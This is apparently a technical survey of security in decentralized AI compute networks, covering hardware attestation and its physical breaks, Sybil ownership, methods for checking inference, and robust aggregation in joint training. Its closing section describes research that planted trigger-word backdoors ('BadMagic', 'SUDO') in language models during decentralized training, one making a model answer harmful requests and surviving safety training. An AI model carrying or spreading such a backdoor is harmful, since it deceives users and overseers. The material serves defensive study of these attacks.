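Attestation moves the check into the hardware. Some recent processors and GPUs support confidential computing, which means they can encrypt a program's memory while it runs, so that the machine's owner can't read it, and can sign a statement about which software they are running. Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) does this for whole virtual machines, and NVIDIA has a matching system for GPUs.

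*Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel® TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (Patidar, Bindra and colleagues, 2026) describes how Targon, a compute platform run by Manifold Labs, combines the two. Targon is designed for providers whose identities are unknown and who may be hostile.

1. A provider with suitable hardware asks for a virtual machine. Targon prepares one, encrypts its disk with a new key, and calculates the fingerprint that its start-up software should have.
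2. Targon leaves the disk key with a key broker, a service that releases it only under set conditions.
3. The provider starts the virtual machine. The processor measures the start-up software and signs a statement, called a quote, containing the result.
4. The broker sends the quote to Intel's verification service. If the signature is genuine and the fingerprint matches, the broker releases the key and the disk opens. If anyone has changed the start-up software, the disk stays locked.
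5. The broker records the machine's internet address. All later checks must come from that address, which makes it harder to copy the virtual machine and run it somewhere else.
6. About every 72 minutes, a validator (here, a participant who checks and scores machines) sends a fresh random number. The GPUs produce a signed NVIDIA report, and the processor includes both in a new quote. A machine that fails gets no more work.

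The random number stops a provider from replaying an old quote, and putting the GPU report inside the processor's quote links the two. This is much stronger evidence than a benchmark, because a cheaper chip can't produce the right signatures however fast it is.

It also concentrates power. The validators have no access to Intel's service, so they can't verify quotes themselves and pass them to Targon's broker instead. Targon also builds the virtual machines and creates the disk keys. Patidar and colleagues leave independent verification by customers to future work, so customers have to trust Targon as well as Intel and NVIDIA.

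The design doesn't cover the theft of Intel's or NVIDIA's root signing keys, or leaks that the manufacturers' own security models exclude. It also can't stop a provider from switching off its machines. Targon's software moves jobs to other machines when one disappears, but this works only while other owners have enough spare capacity, and a customer may still lose unsaved work.

### Physical attacks on trusted hardware

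Manufacturers designed server versions of this technology for datacentres, where guards and locked doors keep attackers away from the machines, but on a compute marketplace the person who might attack a machine has it at home.

In October 2025, researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that extracted attestation keys from fully updated Intel servers. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) report in *TEE.fail* that hobbyists could carry out the attack with less than $1,000 of equipment, whereas earlier work had put the cost of such a set-up at about $170,000. The stolen keys let the researchers sign false attestations for machines with no protection. They also ran GPU programs unprotected while passing NVIDIA's attestation, and extracted secret keys from a protected virtual machine on AMD's latest servers.

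In *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel maintains that such physical attacks are out of scope, as it did for the earlier WireTap and Battering RAM attacks. AMD gives the same reason in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) for not planning mitigations. Monfared and colleagues note that NVIDIA also excludes advanced physical attacks. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel indicated that it can't fix the underlying weakness in existing processors with an update.

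This is a serious problem for Targon's design. Patidar and colleagues assume that an attacker with full physical control of the machine can't forge attestation signatures. TEE.fail had shown nine months earlier that such an attacker can, and Intel's list of affected processors includes both generations they recommend.

A second weakness is that Targon runs servers with several GPUs in a mode that leaves the links between GPUs unencrypted. *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, confirms that a physical attack could expose the data on those links, though the equipment for this may be hard to obtain.

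Some attacks don't need physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) demonstrates a software-only attack that extracts the secret behind the attestation keys of AMD's EPYC Milan server chips. A network that accepts those chips can't safely assume that a valid signature came from a protected machine.

Each TDX machine's certificate contains a unique platform number, so a network that rejects duplicates could limit an attacker to one identity per stolen key. But the attack equipment is reusable and costs under $1,000, so the attacker would probably spend far more on the servers than on the attack.

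### Genuine chips with the same owner

Attestation can show that a chip is genuine, but it can't show that two chips have different owners. A company with 500 suitable servers can start 500 virtual machines and pass every check honestly. Targon's rule about internet addresses doesn't change this, because one company can have many addresses.

In February 2026, Kimwolf, a botnet of hijacked devices, tried to join I2P, a volunteer network for anonymous communication. KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reports that the infected routers trying to join outnumbered I2P's usual membership many times over. One security researcher put that membership at 15,000 to 20,000 devices a day. The infected devices were real, separate machines in many people's homes, so a test only for fake hardware would have passed them even though one group controlled them all.

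Several projects now try to establish where a trusted chip is. Flashbots' *Mind the Gap* describes a method that combines the chip maker's signature with evidence from the datacentre's operator, and Intel has announced its own system for doing this. Flashbots also describes a public registry from Google, where anyone can look up a TDX machine's platform number to see whether the machine belongs to Google. These methods make physical attacks much harder, because a machine kept at someone's home no longer qualifies.

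They also exclude many of the independent owners that compute marketplaces try to attract, and they give the cloud companies a say in who may join. They still don't show how many separate owners there are, since a single customer could rent all 500 machines from Google.

To count owners, a network needs somebody to check company records, contracts or identity documents. This checker is the trusted authority in Douceur's result. It could refuse people it disliked, and an owner could evade it by registering machines through several companies or paying other people to pose as the owners. The checks would still make a secret majority more expensive and leave records for investigators to follow. A network that lets providers stay anonymous, as Targon does, may have hundreds of genuine machines but no reliable way to tell whether one person owns them all.

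## Checking that paid work was done correctly

A provider with a genuine GPU and a known owner can still return bad work. It can substitute a cheaper model, use less precise arithmetic, or add hidden instructions to the prompt, for example to recommend a vitamin supplement. Rerunning every job to check it would double the cost, and rounding can make two machines give different results even when both providers are honest.

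### Why honest machines disagree

AI models do most of their arithmetic with limited precision and round after every addition, so the order of the additions matters. One common 16-bit format, bf16, keeps only eight significant binary digits. It can't store 257, so 256 + 1 rounds back to 256. As a result,

(256 + 1) + 1 = 256, but 256 + (1 + 1) = 258.

A GPU splits long sums among thousands of threads, and the order in which it combines the parts depends on the chip, the software and the data's layout in memory. Allen and colleagues note that results can differ even between repeated runs on the same machine. These rounding differences are usually tiny, but if two tokens are almost equally likely, they can change which one a language model produces next. Because the model generates each token from the ones before it, the rest of the answer may then change too.

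Language models also often choose tokens at random, but this is easier to handle because both machines can use the same random seed. Identical hardware helps too. When Lin and Zhang sent BeeNet sixteen requests with the random choice switched off, the answers from each model matched word for word. The sample was small and the hardware appeared to be identical, so this is weak evidence about a network of mixed GPUs.

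The main methods of checking work differ a great deal in cost and in how far anyone has used them:

| Method | What happens | Extra computing | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Several machines run the job and the most common answer wins | One or two extra runs per job | Company design |
| Random audits | Someone reruns a small sample of finished jobs | Often less than one rerun per provider per day | Live networks |
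| Dispute game | Providers who disagree narrow the dispute to one operation | At least one extra run, on slower software | Prototypes for AI |
| Activation fingerprint | The provider records a few of the model's internal values for a later check | Very little for the provider, a fast rerun for the checker | A real training project |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The provider proves mathematically that it ran the computation | Roughly 10 to 1,600 times the job itself | Small financial models |
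| Game of Coding | The network pays for reports only if they are close together | One run per machine | Theory |

Attestation is a further option, but it depends on trusted chips that someone with physical access can break.

### Three machines and a vote

Crynux's *A Practical Verification Mechanism for Decentralized GPU Sharing* describes the simplest version of a majority vote. The network picks three machines at random and gives them the same job. If one result differs from the other two, the network takes that machine's deposit.

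Suppose one actor owns a share s of the machines on a large network. It controls the vote if the network picks two or three of its machines, which happens with probability

3s²(1 − s) + s³ = 3s² − 2s³.

When three machines vote, an actor with 30% of the machines controls the vote 21.6% of the time, and one with 60% controls it 64.8% of the time. The table also gives the figures for eleven voting machines.

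| Actor's share of machines | Controls a vote of three | Controls a vote of eleven |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.8% | 0.03% |
| 30% | 21.6% | 7.8% |
| 51% | 51.5% | 52.7% |
| 60% | 64.8% | 75.3% |
| 90% | 97.2% | 99.97% |

Adding machines to the vote makes a false result less likely if the actor owns less than half of the network, and more likely if it owns more than half. When a false majority wins, any honest machine in the vote also loses its deposit, because its answer differs from the majority's.

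Crynux argues that deposits can make cheating unprofitable even if honest owners are a small minority. If a job costs $0.10 and an attacker owns 90% of the machines, occasionally losing a vote, and with it a deposit of about $3.50, is enough to cancel out the gains from cheating. This assumes that the attacker cheats without knowing which machines the network has picked. Crynux acknowledges that an attacker could instead cheat only when it controls two of the three machines picked for a job. It would then never lose a deposit, so raising the deposit wouldn't deter it.

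Voting costs three times as much as running the job once. Crynux says a small change would usually cut this to double, presumably by calling the third machine only when the first two disagree. That would also make risk-free cheating harder, because the attacker would need to control both of the first two machines. An attacker with 30% of the machines would control both 9% of the time.

The method works only for jobs that give identical results on every machine. It also shows the customer's data to three providers instead of one.

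### Random audits

Auditing a sample of jobs is much cheaper than running every job twice. As with spot checks on hardware, the penalty then has to make up for the small chance of getting caught. In their design for the Open Inference Market, Lin and Zhang work out how large it must be, using these quantities:

- p is the probability that an auditor checks a given job.
- d is the probability that the audit detects cheating if there was any.
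- B is the provider's deposit.
- E is the money the provider has earned but not yet received.
- g is what the provider gains by cheating on the job.

A provider that cheats gains g. With probability p × d it gets caught and loses both its deposit and its pending earnings, so its expected loss is p·d·(B + E). Cheating therefore doesn't pay on average if

p·d·(B + E) ≥ g.

If this holds for every job, no pattern of cheating can earn more than honest work, because each extra attempt has an expected profit of zero or less. Starting again under a new name doesn't help, since a new identity has no pending earnings and faces much more frequent audits.

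A provider that completes 2,000 jobs a day and waits seven days for each payment has 14,000 pending payments to lose if it is caught cheating. As long as honest work is profitable, cheating on a job can't save the provider more than the job's price. If there is no deposit and auditors catch 90% of the cheating they examine, the network has to check at least one job in 12,600 (0.9 × 14,000) to make cheating unprofitable, or 0.16 jobs a day. Lin and Zhang double this rate for safety, which gives about 0.32 reruns per provider per day, or roughly one every three days.

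A provider with ten times as many jobs has ten times as much money pending, so the network can check one-tenth the share of its jobs, which keeps the number of audits per day the same. New providers need more checking. One that will handle 2,000 jobs a day needs about 21 reruns before its pending earnings build up.

### The limit on false accusations

Audits also accuse some honest providers. Let f be the probability that an audit wrongly finds cheating, and r the payment for a job. Ignoring the deposit, an honest provider expects to lose p·f·E per job to false accusations. If it will put up with losing at most a share ε of its income this way, the network needs

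p·f·E ≤ ε·r.

Let γ be the gain from cheating as a share of the payment, so that g = γ·r. Deterrence then requires p·d·E ≥ γ·r. Both conditions can hold only if

f/d ≤ ε/γ.

With ε = 1%, γ = 1 and d = 0.9, no more than 0.9% of audits of honest work may end in a false accusation. If the rate is 1%, no audit frequency works. Auditing more often or holding payments for longer would increase both the deterrent to cheating and the penalty on honest providers in the same proportion. Rounding differences can therefore make auditing uneconomic as well as inaccurate.

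All of this assumes that auditors don't collude with providers. Lin and Zhang state this assumption, but outsiders can't yet check whether it holds for BeeNet, because BeeNet's operator runs the audits.

### Why taking part of a deposit can fail

Many networks take only part of a provider's deposit when they catch it cheating, partly because audits make mistakes. *Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference* (Shang, Yu and Chen, 2026) shows that this can leave persistent cheating profitable. Suppose each detected offence costs a provider 20% of its remaining deposit. After three offences, about half the deposit is left, so the next penalty will be about half as large as the first, while the provider still saves just as much by running a cheaper model.

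The usual test asks only whether the first penalty is large enough. If S is the initial stake and α is the fraction taken, the test is p·α·S ≥ g. For a provider that keeps working, Shang and colleagues derive a stricter requirement:

p·α·S ≥ g × (1 + δ·p·α / (1 − δ)),

where δ is roughly the chance that the provider remains in the network for another day. With p = 1%, α = 20% and δ = 0.95, the expected penalty has to be 3.8% larger than the usual test suggests. The gap grows without limit as δ approaches 1, so it matters most for the most committed providers.

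Shang and colleagues applied this to three systems, EigenAI, VeriLLM and Sertn, and estimated that constant cheating could add between 1.5% and 8% to a provider's profit. Confiscating a cheater's entire stake removes the problem, but an honest provider could then lose its entire stake over one false accusation. They propose auditing suspicious providers more often, penalising them more heavily and delaying withdrawals. In simulations, this reduced the profit from the strongest cheating strategies by 31% to 54%. Their main model assumes an honest verifier, and they leave collusion as an open problem.

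### Narrowing a dispute to one operation

Two providers who disagree must at some point have done the same calculation on the same numbers and reported different results. If a referee can find that point, it can settle the dispute by redoing one small calculation. Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025), in *Verde*, a system from Gensyn, use this idea to check both training and inference. In a training dispute:

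1. Both providers save fingerprints of the model at regular checkpoints. The referee compares them and finds the first pair that differ.
2. The providers rerun the stretch just before that checkpoint, saving fingerprints more often. With 20 checkpoints per round, a dispute over 8,000 training steps shrinks to 400 steps, then 20, then one.
3. They divide that step into individual operations, such as matrix multiplications. The referee finds the first operation where their records differ.
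4. If they used different inputs or the wrong operation, the records show who is at fault. If only the outputs differ, the referee performs the operation itself.

The providers rerun less than 6% of the job, and the referee needs about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model. If at least one provider is honest, the referee accepts its answer however many others lie, which a majority vote can't guarantee. But if all the providers return the same false answer, the customer accepts it because there is no dispute.

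Rounding differences would make honest providers appear to have cheated, so Gensyn wrote a software library, RepOps, that performs additions in the same order on every GPU. Fixing the order prevents some calculations from running in parallel. On a Llama model with about a billion parameters, inference took 58% longer on an NVIDIA A100 and 218% longer on the older T4. Having two A100 providers run the same job would therefore take about 3.2 times the computing time of one ordinary run. The tested version also worked only on single GPUs and in 32-bit precision, while large models usually run on several GPUs at lower precision.

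*TAO* (2025), a proposal unrelated to Bittensor's token of that name, avoids the slowdown by accepting small differences between machines' results. It measures how far honest machines normally diverge on each operation, and anyone who submits a result outside that range can lose a dispute. The final decision uses either a theoretical error limit, which takes little computation to check but may let some cheating through, or a committee vote, which is stricter but depends on the committee being honest.

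A network can also skip the second run and accept one provider's answer unless somebody challenges it in time. Arbitrum and Optimism, which process transactions for Ethereum, use this "optimistic" method. The method needs at least one honest watcher who reruns the job, but watchers earn little from catching cheats if cheating is rare. Watchers often have several days to challenge an answer, because an attacker who can censor the blockchain could block challenges until a shorter period ran out.

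Gensyn built and benchmarked Verde's dispute system but deferred provider payments and an on-chain referee to later work. Allen and colleagues consider Verde unsuitable for direct use in a smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain, because the referee may have to multiply large matrices.

### Fingerprints of a model's internal values

An auditor can compare the calculations behind two answers, so the answers don't need to match word for word. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) does this with a model's activations, the intermediate numbers the model computes while producing an answer. For every 32 tokens, the provider records the 128 largest activations in the last layer, since rounding errors affect large values less. These fit into a 258-byte fingerprint.

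The auditor later feeds the whole answer through the model and compares the activations with the fingerprint. This is much faster than generating the answer, because a GPU can process many existing tokens at once but has to generate new ones one by one. On a 13-billion-parameter model, making the fingerprint took 0.26 milliseconds per token, and checking it took 81 milliseconds.

The test rejects an answer if more than 38 of the 128 values have the wrong order of magnitude, or if the finer digits differ too much. In the experiments, honest and dishonest runs were far apart:

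| What the provider did | Values with the wrong order of magnitude |
|---|---|
| Ran the right model on different GPUs or software | 28 at most |
| Added a hidden instruction to praise tacos | 67 at least |
| Added a hidden instruction to advertise a supplement | 95 at least |
| Ran a different model | 125 at least |

Ong and colleagues found no false accusations and no missed cheating, but they chose the thresholds after seeing results from the same experiments, so this isn't an independent test. Even a fresh test of 400 honest runs with no false accusations would show only that the true rate of false accusations is probably below about 0.75%, which is uncomfortably close to the 0.9% limit in the audit example.

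A provider can also get round the method by having a small model write the answer, then running the large model once over the finished text to make a valid fingerprint. Slight changes to the prompt or the model are hard to detect, and so is a switch from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic, which is one of the more tempting ways to save money.

*INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a project that used TOPLOC while training a reasoning model with the help of untrusted machines. Validators checked the machines' answers, sometimes only in random batches, and penalised machines whose answers failed. They also checked how the machines chose their tokens, which should help against the small-model trick.

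### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets a provider show that it ran a computation correctly without revealing private data such as the model's parameters. Anyone can check the proof without trusting the provider, an auditor or a majority of machines.

Many of these systems use sumcheck, which tests a claim about a huge sum without adding it up. For example, a provider might claim that the values of h(x, y) = x + 2y add up to 6 over the four combinations of x and y equal to 0 or 1.

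1. The provider adds up the two values of y and sends the result, 2x + 2. The verifier tries x = 0 and x = 1, and gets 2 + 4 = 6.
2. The verifier picks a random number for x, say 5. The expression gives 12, so the provider now has to justify 12.
3. The provider sends h(5, y) = 5 + 2y. The verifier tries y = 0 and y = 1, and gets 5 + 7 = 12.
4. The verifier picks a random number for y, say 3. The expression gives 11, and h(5, 3) is also 11, so the claim passes.

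If the provider claimed 7, it would have to send a false line in the first step. Two different lines cross at most once, so a check at a random number from a very large range would almost certainly catch the false one. A sum of a billion terms needs only about thirty rounds. To check a neural network, the verifier starts from the output and works back through the layers, repeating the process.

Making the proof is the slowest step. *zkComposer* (Sanjaya, Giannoula and colleagues, 2026) measured one leading system, zkGPT, on the small language model GPT-2. Inference on 64 tokens took 0.095 seconds and the proof took 147.7 seconds, about 1,560 times as long. The proof also needed 240 gigabytes of memory. Sanjaya and colleagues made proofs up to 6.84 times faster by splitting them into parts that run in parallel, but a proof would still take more than 200 times as long as inference.

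*FlashProve-Next* (2026) reports a proof for one answer from a model with 0.6 billion parameters. The answer took 3.84 seconds to generate, the proof took 65 minutes, and checking the proof took 12 seconds. Anyone with the model could rerun the job faster than check the proof, so the benefit here is keeping the model and its hidden instructions private. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) finds slowdowns of roughly 10 to 1,000 times in published systems that give a comparison.

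Checking is rapidly getting faster. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) lists an earlier system that took 150 seconds per token on an 8-billion-parameter model. *Sable* (2026) reports figures for a 32-billion-parameter model that work out at about 0.02 seconds per token. Better hardware explains some of the gain, and Sable doesn't yet keep the model's parameters secret.

Other researchers save time by accepting a weaker guarantee. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method in which the provider commits to all of its intermediate values, then reveals a few for checking. On a 7-billion-parameter model, the commitment took 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a full proof. The method relies on the empirical assumption that different models produce distinguishable intermediate values, which could be wrong for some models.

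*Hollow-LLM Attack* (2026) points out that if a model's parameters are secret, even a full proof shows only that some set of parameters gives the reported answer, so a provider could use parameters that need hardly any computation. The verifier therefore needs to know that the proof refers to the right model, which is easier if the model is public and has a known fingerprint.

*Beyond Training* (2026), a review of which checks on AI are ready for use, found that none of the four vendors it examined offered these proofs, and concluded that the proofs still need research and development. They are more practical for smaller models. Allen and colleagues describe a lending company, Qiro, that uses such proofs to show investors that it ran the stated credit-risk model.

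### Game of Coding

Majority votes fail when most machines are dishonest. *Game of Coding* (2024) proposed a way to get useful results even then, by relying on the attacker's wish to get paid. Akbari Nodehi, Cadambe and Maddah-Ali (2026) explain the method in a tutorial of the same name.

Several machines report a number, such as a measurement or the result of a calculation. Honest reports are within Δ of the truth. The network accepts the reports only if the highest and lowest are no more than η × Δ apart, and it uses the midpoint of those two as its answer. If it rejects the reports, it pays nobody. An attacker wants to move the answer as far as possible, but if its report makes the gap too wide, it loses both its payment and its influence on the answer.

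Suppose the true value is 100, Δ is 1 and η is 6. If an honest machine reports 100 and the attacker reports 106, the network accepts both and answers with their midpoint, 103. A report of 107 would lead to a rejection. Extra machines don't help the attacker, because only the two extremes count. If the attacker supplied both extremes, say 97 and 103, the midpoint would be 100. The method therefore resists Sybil attacks as long as at least one machine is honest.

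The network has to choose η before the attacker responds. In one of the tutorial's examples, a strict η of 2 gives an acceptance rate of only 37% and a typical error of about 1.4 times Δ. The best η for that network is 6.75, which raises the acceptance rate to 81% but the typical error to about 3.2 times Δ. An error that large might be tolerable in an estimate, but it would make a bank balance useless.

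*Game of Coding under Computation-Dependent Adversarial Noise* (Akbari Nodehi and Maddah-Ali, 2026) later proved that an attacker gains nothing extra by adapting its false answers to the true value. The method still needs answers that have a midpoint between them, so it suits numbers and lists of numbers much better than text. It could in principle apply to the updates machines send during joint training, where poisoned updates are a separate problem. Nobody appears to have deployed it on a compute marketplace.

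### When one owner has both the workers and the checkers

The protection that a dispute game offers over a majority vote is largest when one owner has a minority of the machines. These are the chances of getting a false answer accepted when the network picks three machines at random and any referee is honest:

| Owner's share of machines | Majority vote | Dispute game |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 21.6% | 2.7% |
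| 60% | 64.8% | 21.6% |
| 90% | 97.2% | 72.9% |

An owner that also controls the referee can win every dispute. Game of Coding has no referee, but it too fails completely if one owner holds all the machines. With ten machines instead of three, an owner with 60% of the network would hold all ten only 0.6% of the time.

Audits cost little, but a provider that also controls some of the auditors can undermine them. If it controls 30% of the auditing and the network assigns audits at random, the network needs 43% more audits to deter it, because its own auditors never report it. The greater danger is that it can falsely accuse every honest competitor it audits.

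In Lin and Zhang's example, each provider faces 0.32 audits a day, and the hostile auditors would carry out about 0.095 of these. Over the seven days that a payment is pending, an honest provider has about a 49% chance of at least one false accusation, so it would lose roughly half its income. Even if the hostile auditors did only 1% of the auditing, honest providers would lose about 2% of their income, twice what the example allows. Independent appeals or several auditors checking each other could reverse these losses, but somebody outside the owner's control has to run the appeals.

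Random selection matters as much as the number of honest machines, because an owner that controls the job-assignment software could also assign the checks to its own machines. Anyone could use the public random number in Lin and Zhang's design to recompute which jobs an auditor should have checked. This would expose missing audits, but not dishonest verdicts.

Activation fingerprints make a dishonest verdict easier to challenge, because a second auditor with the model, the prompt and the answer can repeat the check later. But the network has to keep the customer's data until then, which adds to the privacy risk. Of these methods, only zero-knowledge proofs are largely unaffected by common ownership, because customers can verify the proof themselves.

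### When an attacker accepts losses

Deposits and audits deter a provider from cheating to save electricity, but they do much less to deter someone who wants one particular answer to be wrong. At the audit rate in Lin and Zhang's example, the expected penalty for one false answer is about two job payments. At BeeNet's prices, an owner earns $0.000056 for an answer of 1,000 tokens, so falsifying it would cost about a hundredth of a cent on average.

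Raising the deposit is an impractical remedy. If the false answer were worth $1,000 to the attacker, a provider with 2,000 jobs a day would need to have about $7 million at risk for the attack to be unprofitable. If the network audited every job, about $1,100 would be enough, but the network would lose the savings from sampling. Audits also usually happen after the customer has received the answer, so taking the provider's money may not undo the harm.

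A dispute game can stop a false answer before the customer relies on it, but an attacker can still cause delays. With two providers per job, an actor with 30% of the machines would be only one of the two on 42% of jobs, and could force a dispute on all of them. It would be both providers on another 9%, where it could return a false answer with no other provider to dispute it.

Ong and colleagues warn that fingerprints can also reject honest work, because a customer might search for prompts that produce unusually large rounding errors. A competitor could do this by posing as a customer, and would lose only the price of the jobs.

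Game of Coding depends most directly on the attacker wanting to get paid. In one of the tutorial's examples, the attacker still benefits somewhat when the network rejects the reports. The network's best choice is then the strictest setting, and the attacker responds by making it reject everything, so the customer gets no result, true or false.

A zero-knowledge proof resists capture better, because spending more money doesn't make a false proof pass. The attacker can still refuse to provide a proof, so the customer needs access to another provider. If a model is too large for its output to be proved at a reasonable cost, a customer with a lot at stake can wait until several providers, verified to have separate owners, return the same answer.

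## Keeping one participant from controlling a jointly trained model

A customer can check an important answer by asking several providers for it and seeing whether they agree. This doesn't work for joint training, because honest participants train on different data and so send in different results. The method used to combine those results largely determines how much one participant can influence the model.

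### How strangers train one model

A language model contains billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training changes them little by little to reduce the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text. Strangers usually share the work like this:

1. Everyone starts a round with the same copy of the model.
2. Each participant trains its copy on different data for a while.
3. It works out how far its parameters have moved, and sends this change, called an update, to the others.
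4. The network combines the updates into one change, which everyone applies to the original copy.

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports rounds of 20 minutes of training followed by about 70 seconds of exchanging updates over ordinary internet connections.

Participants can also divide the work by each holding a few layers of the model and passing intermediate results along a chain. In reinforcement learning, where a model learns from scored attempts at a task, they can share their models' answers instead of updates.

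### Averages, medians and clipping

Suppose nine honest participants want to change one parameter by 0.8, 0.9, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.1 and 1.2. These add up to 9. A tenth participant wants the parameter to move by −5 instead, so it sends a number x for which

(9 + x) / 10 = −5.

The answer is x = −59. More honest participants wouldn't help much. With 99 of them averaging 1, the attacker would send −599.

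Other ways of combining the same ten numbers limit the damage:

| Rule | What it does | Result | Bad participants it tolerates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | Counts every number in full | −5 | None |
| Median | Takes the middle of the sorted numbers | 1.0 | Fewer than half |
| Trimmed mean | Drops the largest and smallest tenth, then averages the rest | 0.975 | Up to the fraction dropped from each end |
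| Clipping | Shrinks any number beyond a limit, here 2, and then averages | 0.7 | No fixed share |

The median and trimmed mean treat each parameter separately. For m participants, *Defending Against Saddle Point Attack in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) defines the trimmed mean as the sum of the values left after dropping a fraction β from each end, divided by (1 − 2β)m. *Communication-efficient Byzantine-robust distributed learning with statistical guarantee* (2021) requires β to be below one half, since otherwise no values would remain.

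β must also be chosen in advance, which means guessing the number of attackers, as *Mitigating Sybil Attacks on Differential Privacy based Federated Learning* (2020) points out. If a network drops only the highest and lowest values and three of its ten participants are hostile, two hostile values can remain in the average.

In experiments with 40 machines, *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) found that bad updates severely reduced the accuracy of a model trained with plain averaging. Using the median or trimmed mean instead improved accuracy considerably. But an attacker can still influence the model by sending values within the range that the rule accepts. The theoretical limit on the error attackers can add grows with the square root of the number of parameters for the median, and in direct proportion to it for the trimmed mean. These are worst-case limits, but they offer little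 reassurance about a model with billions of parameters.

Clipping limits how much each participant can contribute, so its protection depends on how well the honest participants agree. Suppose all updates have the same length, but only a quarter of each honest update points in the shared direction. The rest is noise that cancels out. If attackers with a share s of the places all push in exactly the opposite direction, they reverse the model's progress when

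s > (1 − s) / 4,

which means more than 20% of the participants.

### How extra identities defeat the median

The median includes one value per identity, even when one person owns several identities. In the ten-person example, the attacker could register ten identities and outnumber the nine honest participants. If all ten sent −5, the median would be −5 and the honest values would look like outliers.

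*Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records* (2026) tested this on a medical prediction model, using a score where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. When a third of the participants were Sybils, the median produced a model that scored 0.892. When half were Sybils, the score fell to 0.500, and the trimmed mean and Krum, a rule that selects an update close to its neighbours, scored even lower. Another defence, based on the median size of the updates, failed when 60% of the participants were Sybils, because the Sybils then set the median.

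One defence ignored participants whose past updates all pointed the same way. It kept the score at 0.888 when 60% of participants were Sybils (fake identities controlled by an attacker), until the attackers adapted their updates to evade it. A network therefore can't get an honest majority from the rule it uses to combine updates, and still needs deposits, hardware tests or identity checks.

### When an accepted update earns money

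Payment gives people another reason to manipulate the rule. Song, Galhotra and Mehnaz (2026), in *Benchmarking Robust Aggregation in Gradient Data Marketplaces*, simulated a market in which a buyer pays sellers for updates to its model. No such market operates at scale yet. In the standard test, three of the ten sellers tried to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger.

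They compared a plain average with eleven robust rules on five datasets. These are some of the results for recognising images from 100 categories:

| Rule | Model's accuracy | Backdoor success | Honest sellers accepted | Malicious sellers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 46.3% | 79.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Trimmed mean | 46.4% | 80.1% | Doesn't reject sellers | Doesn't reject sellers |
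| Multi-Krum | 19.1% | 90.7% | 17.7% | 58.6% |
| FLTrust | 48.4% | 79.8% | 98.6% | 96.1% |
| MartFL | 46.9% | 74.9% | 62.5% | 42.3% |

Multi-Krum favours updates that are close to one another, FLTrust compares each update with one computed from the buyer's own data, and MartFL looks for clusters of similar sellers. The trimmed mean gave no protection here, probably because backdoored updates needn't contain extreme values. Multi-Krum rejected most honest sellers, whose data differed, while accepting more than half of the malicious ones.

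The rules sometimes worked. On handwritten characters, Multi-Krum rejected every malicious seller and cut the backdoor's success rate to 5.3%, although it also rejected more than half of the honest sellers. A buyer would have trouble predicting which result they would get.

Song and colleagues also tried attacks designed to win payments. Several Sybils estimated the centre of the honest updates and sent nearly identical updates close to it. This shifted what MartFL treated as normal towards their updates, and MartFL accepted 80% of the malicious sellers. Even a single seller, learning by trial and error, reached an acceptance rate of about 60% after 11 to 20 rounds.

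Unpaid honest sellers may also leave. When they quit after two unpaid rounds in a row, all the sellers in MartFL's market were malicious by the fifth task. When they tolerated five unpaid rounds, 39% of the sellers were malicious.

The buyer's trusted dataset is another weak point. FLTrust uses it to produce a reference update and compares each seller's update with that, so a dishonest buyer can rig the comparison. In one attack, the buyer added noise to the reference update at right angles to a favoured seller's update. This hardly affected the favoured seller's similarity score but lowered everyone else's. FLTrust then accepted the favoured seller every time, and the honest sellers only about 40–70% of the time. MartFL resisted this attack because it relies on comparing sellers with one another.

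Training can also fail when the buyer is honest. With a very unrepresentative trusted dataset, it collapsed to the level of guessing in seven out of ten runs. Song and colleagues conclude that filtering updates by distance can't secure these markets. Their evidence comes from fairly small models and mostly from ten sellers, so it doesn't prove that every such filter will fail, but it is a strong reason not to rely on one.

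### Backdoors planted by a minority

A majority makes an attack on the combining rule easy, but recent experiments with language models show that an attacker may not need one.

*Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée et al., 2026) describes an experiment in which 16 machines adapted a language model by averaging updates with their neighbours. One machine trained its copy to refuse any request containing the word "BadMagic". Honest machines picked up the behaviour and passed it on, although their own data was not poisoned. By the last round, the most affected honest machine refused up to 78% of requests containing the trigger, compared with 5% in a run without an attacker. The attack had little visible effect during the first twelve rounds.

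The CHORUS defence lets each machine test its neighbours' updates for signs of a planted refusal and share the results. It reduced the attack's average success rate among the attacker's neighbours from 48–63% to at most 2.2%, while rejecting no more than 4.7% of honest updates. But it tests specifically for refusals, and it requires an honest majority in every neighbourhood, which an attacker with enough identities could prevent by surrounding an honest machine.

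A participant who holds only part of the model can also plant a backdoor in it. In *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training*, Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues (2026) split a one-billion-parameter model into four stages and gave the attacker the second. The attacker never saw the users' text or the model's final answers. It prepared a backdoored version of its stage beforehand, using the public base model, and added a tenth of the difference every 25 training steps.

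The finished model answered 94% of harmful requests when they included the word "SUDO", compared with about 20% for a model trained without the attack. Its loss on the ordinary training task hardly changed, so watching the loss wouldn't have exposed the backdoor. After further safety training, the backdoor still worked on more than 60% of the requests. When the attacker instead added the whole backdoor at the start, safety training removed it.

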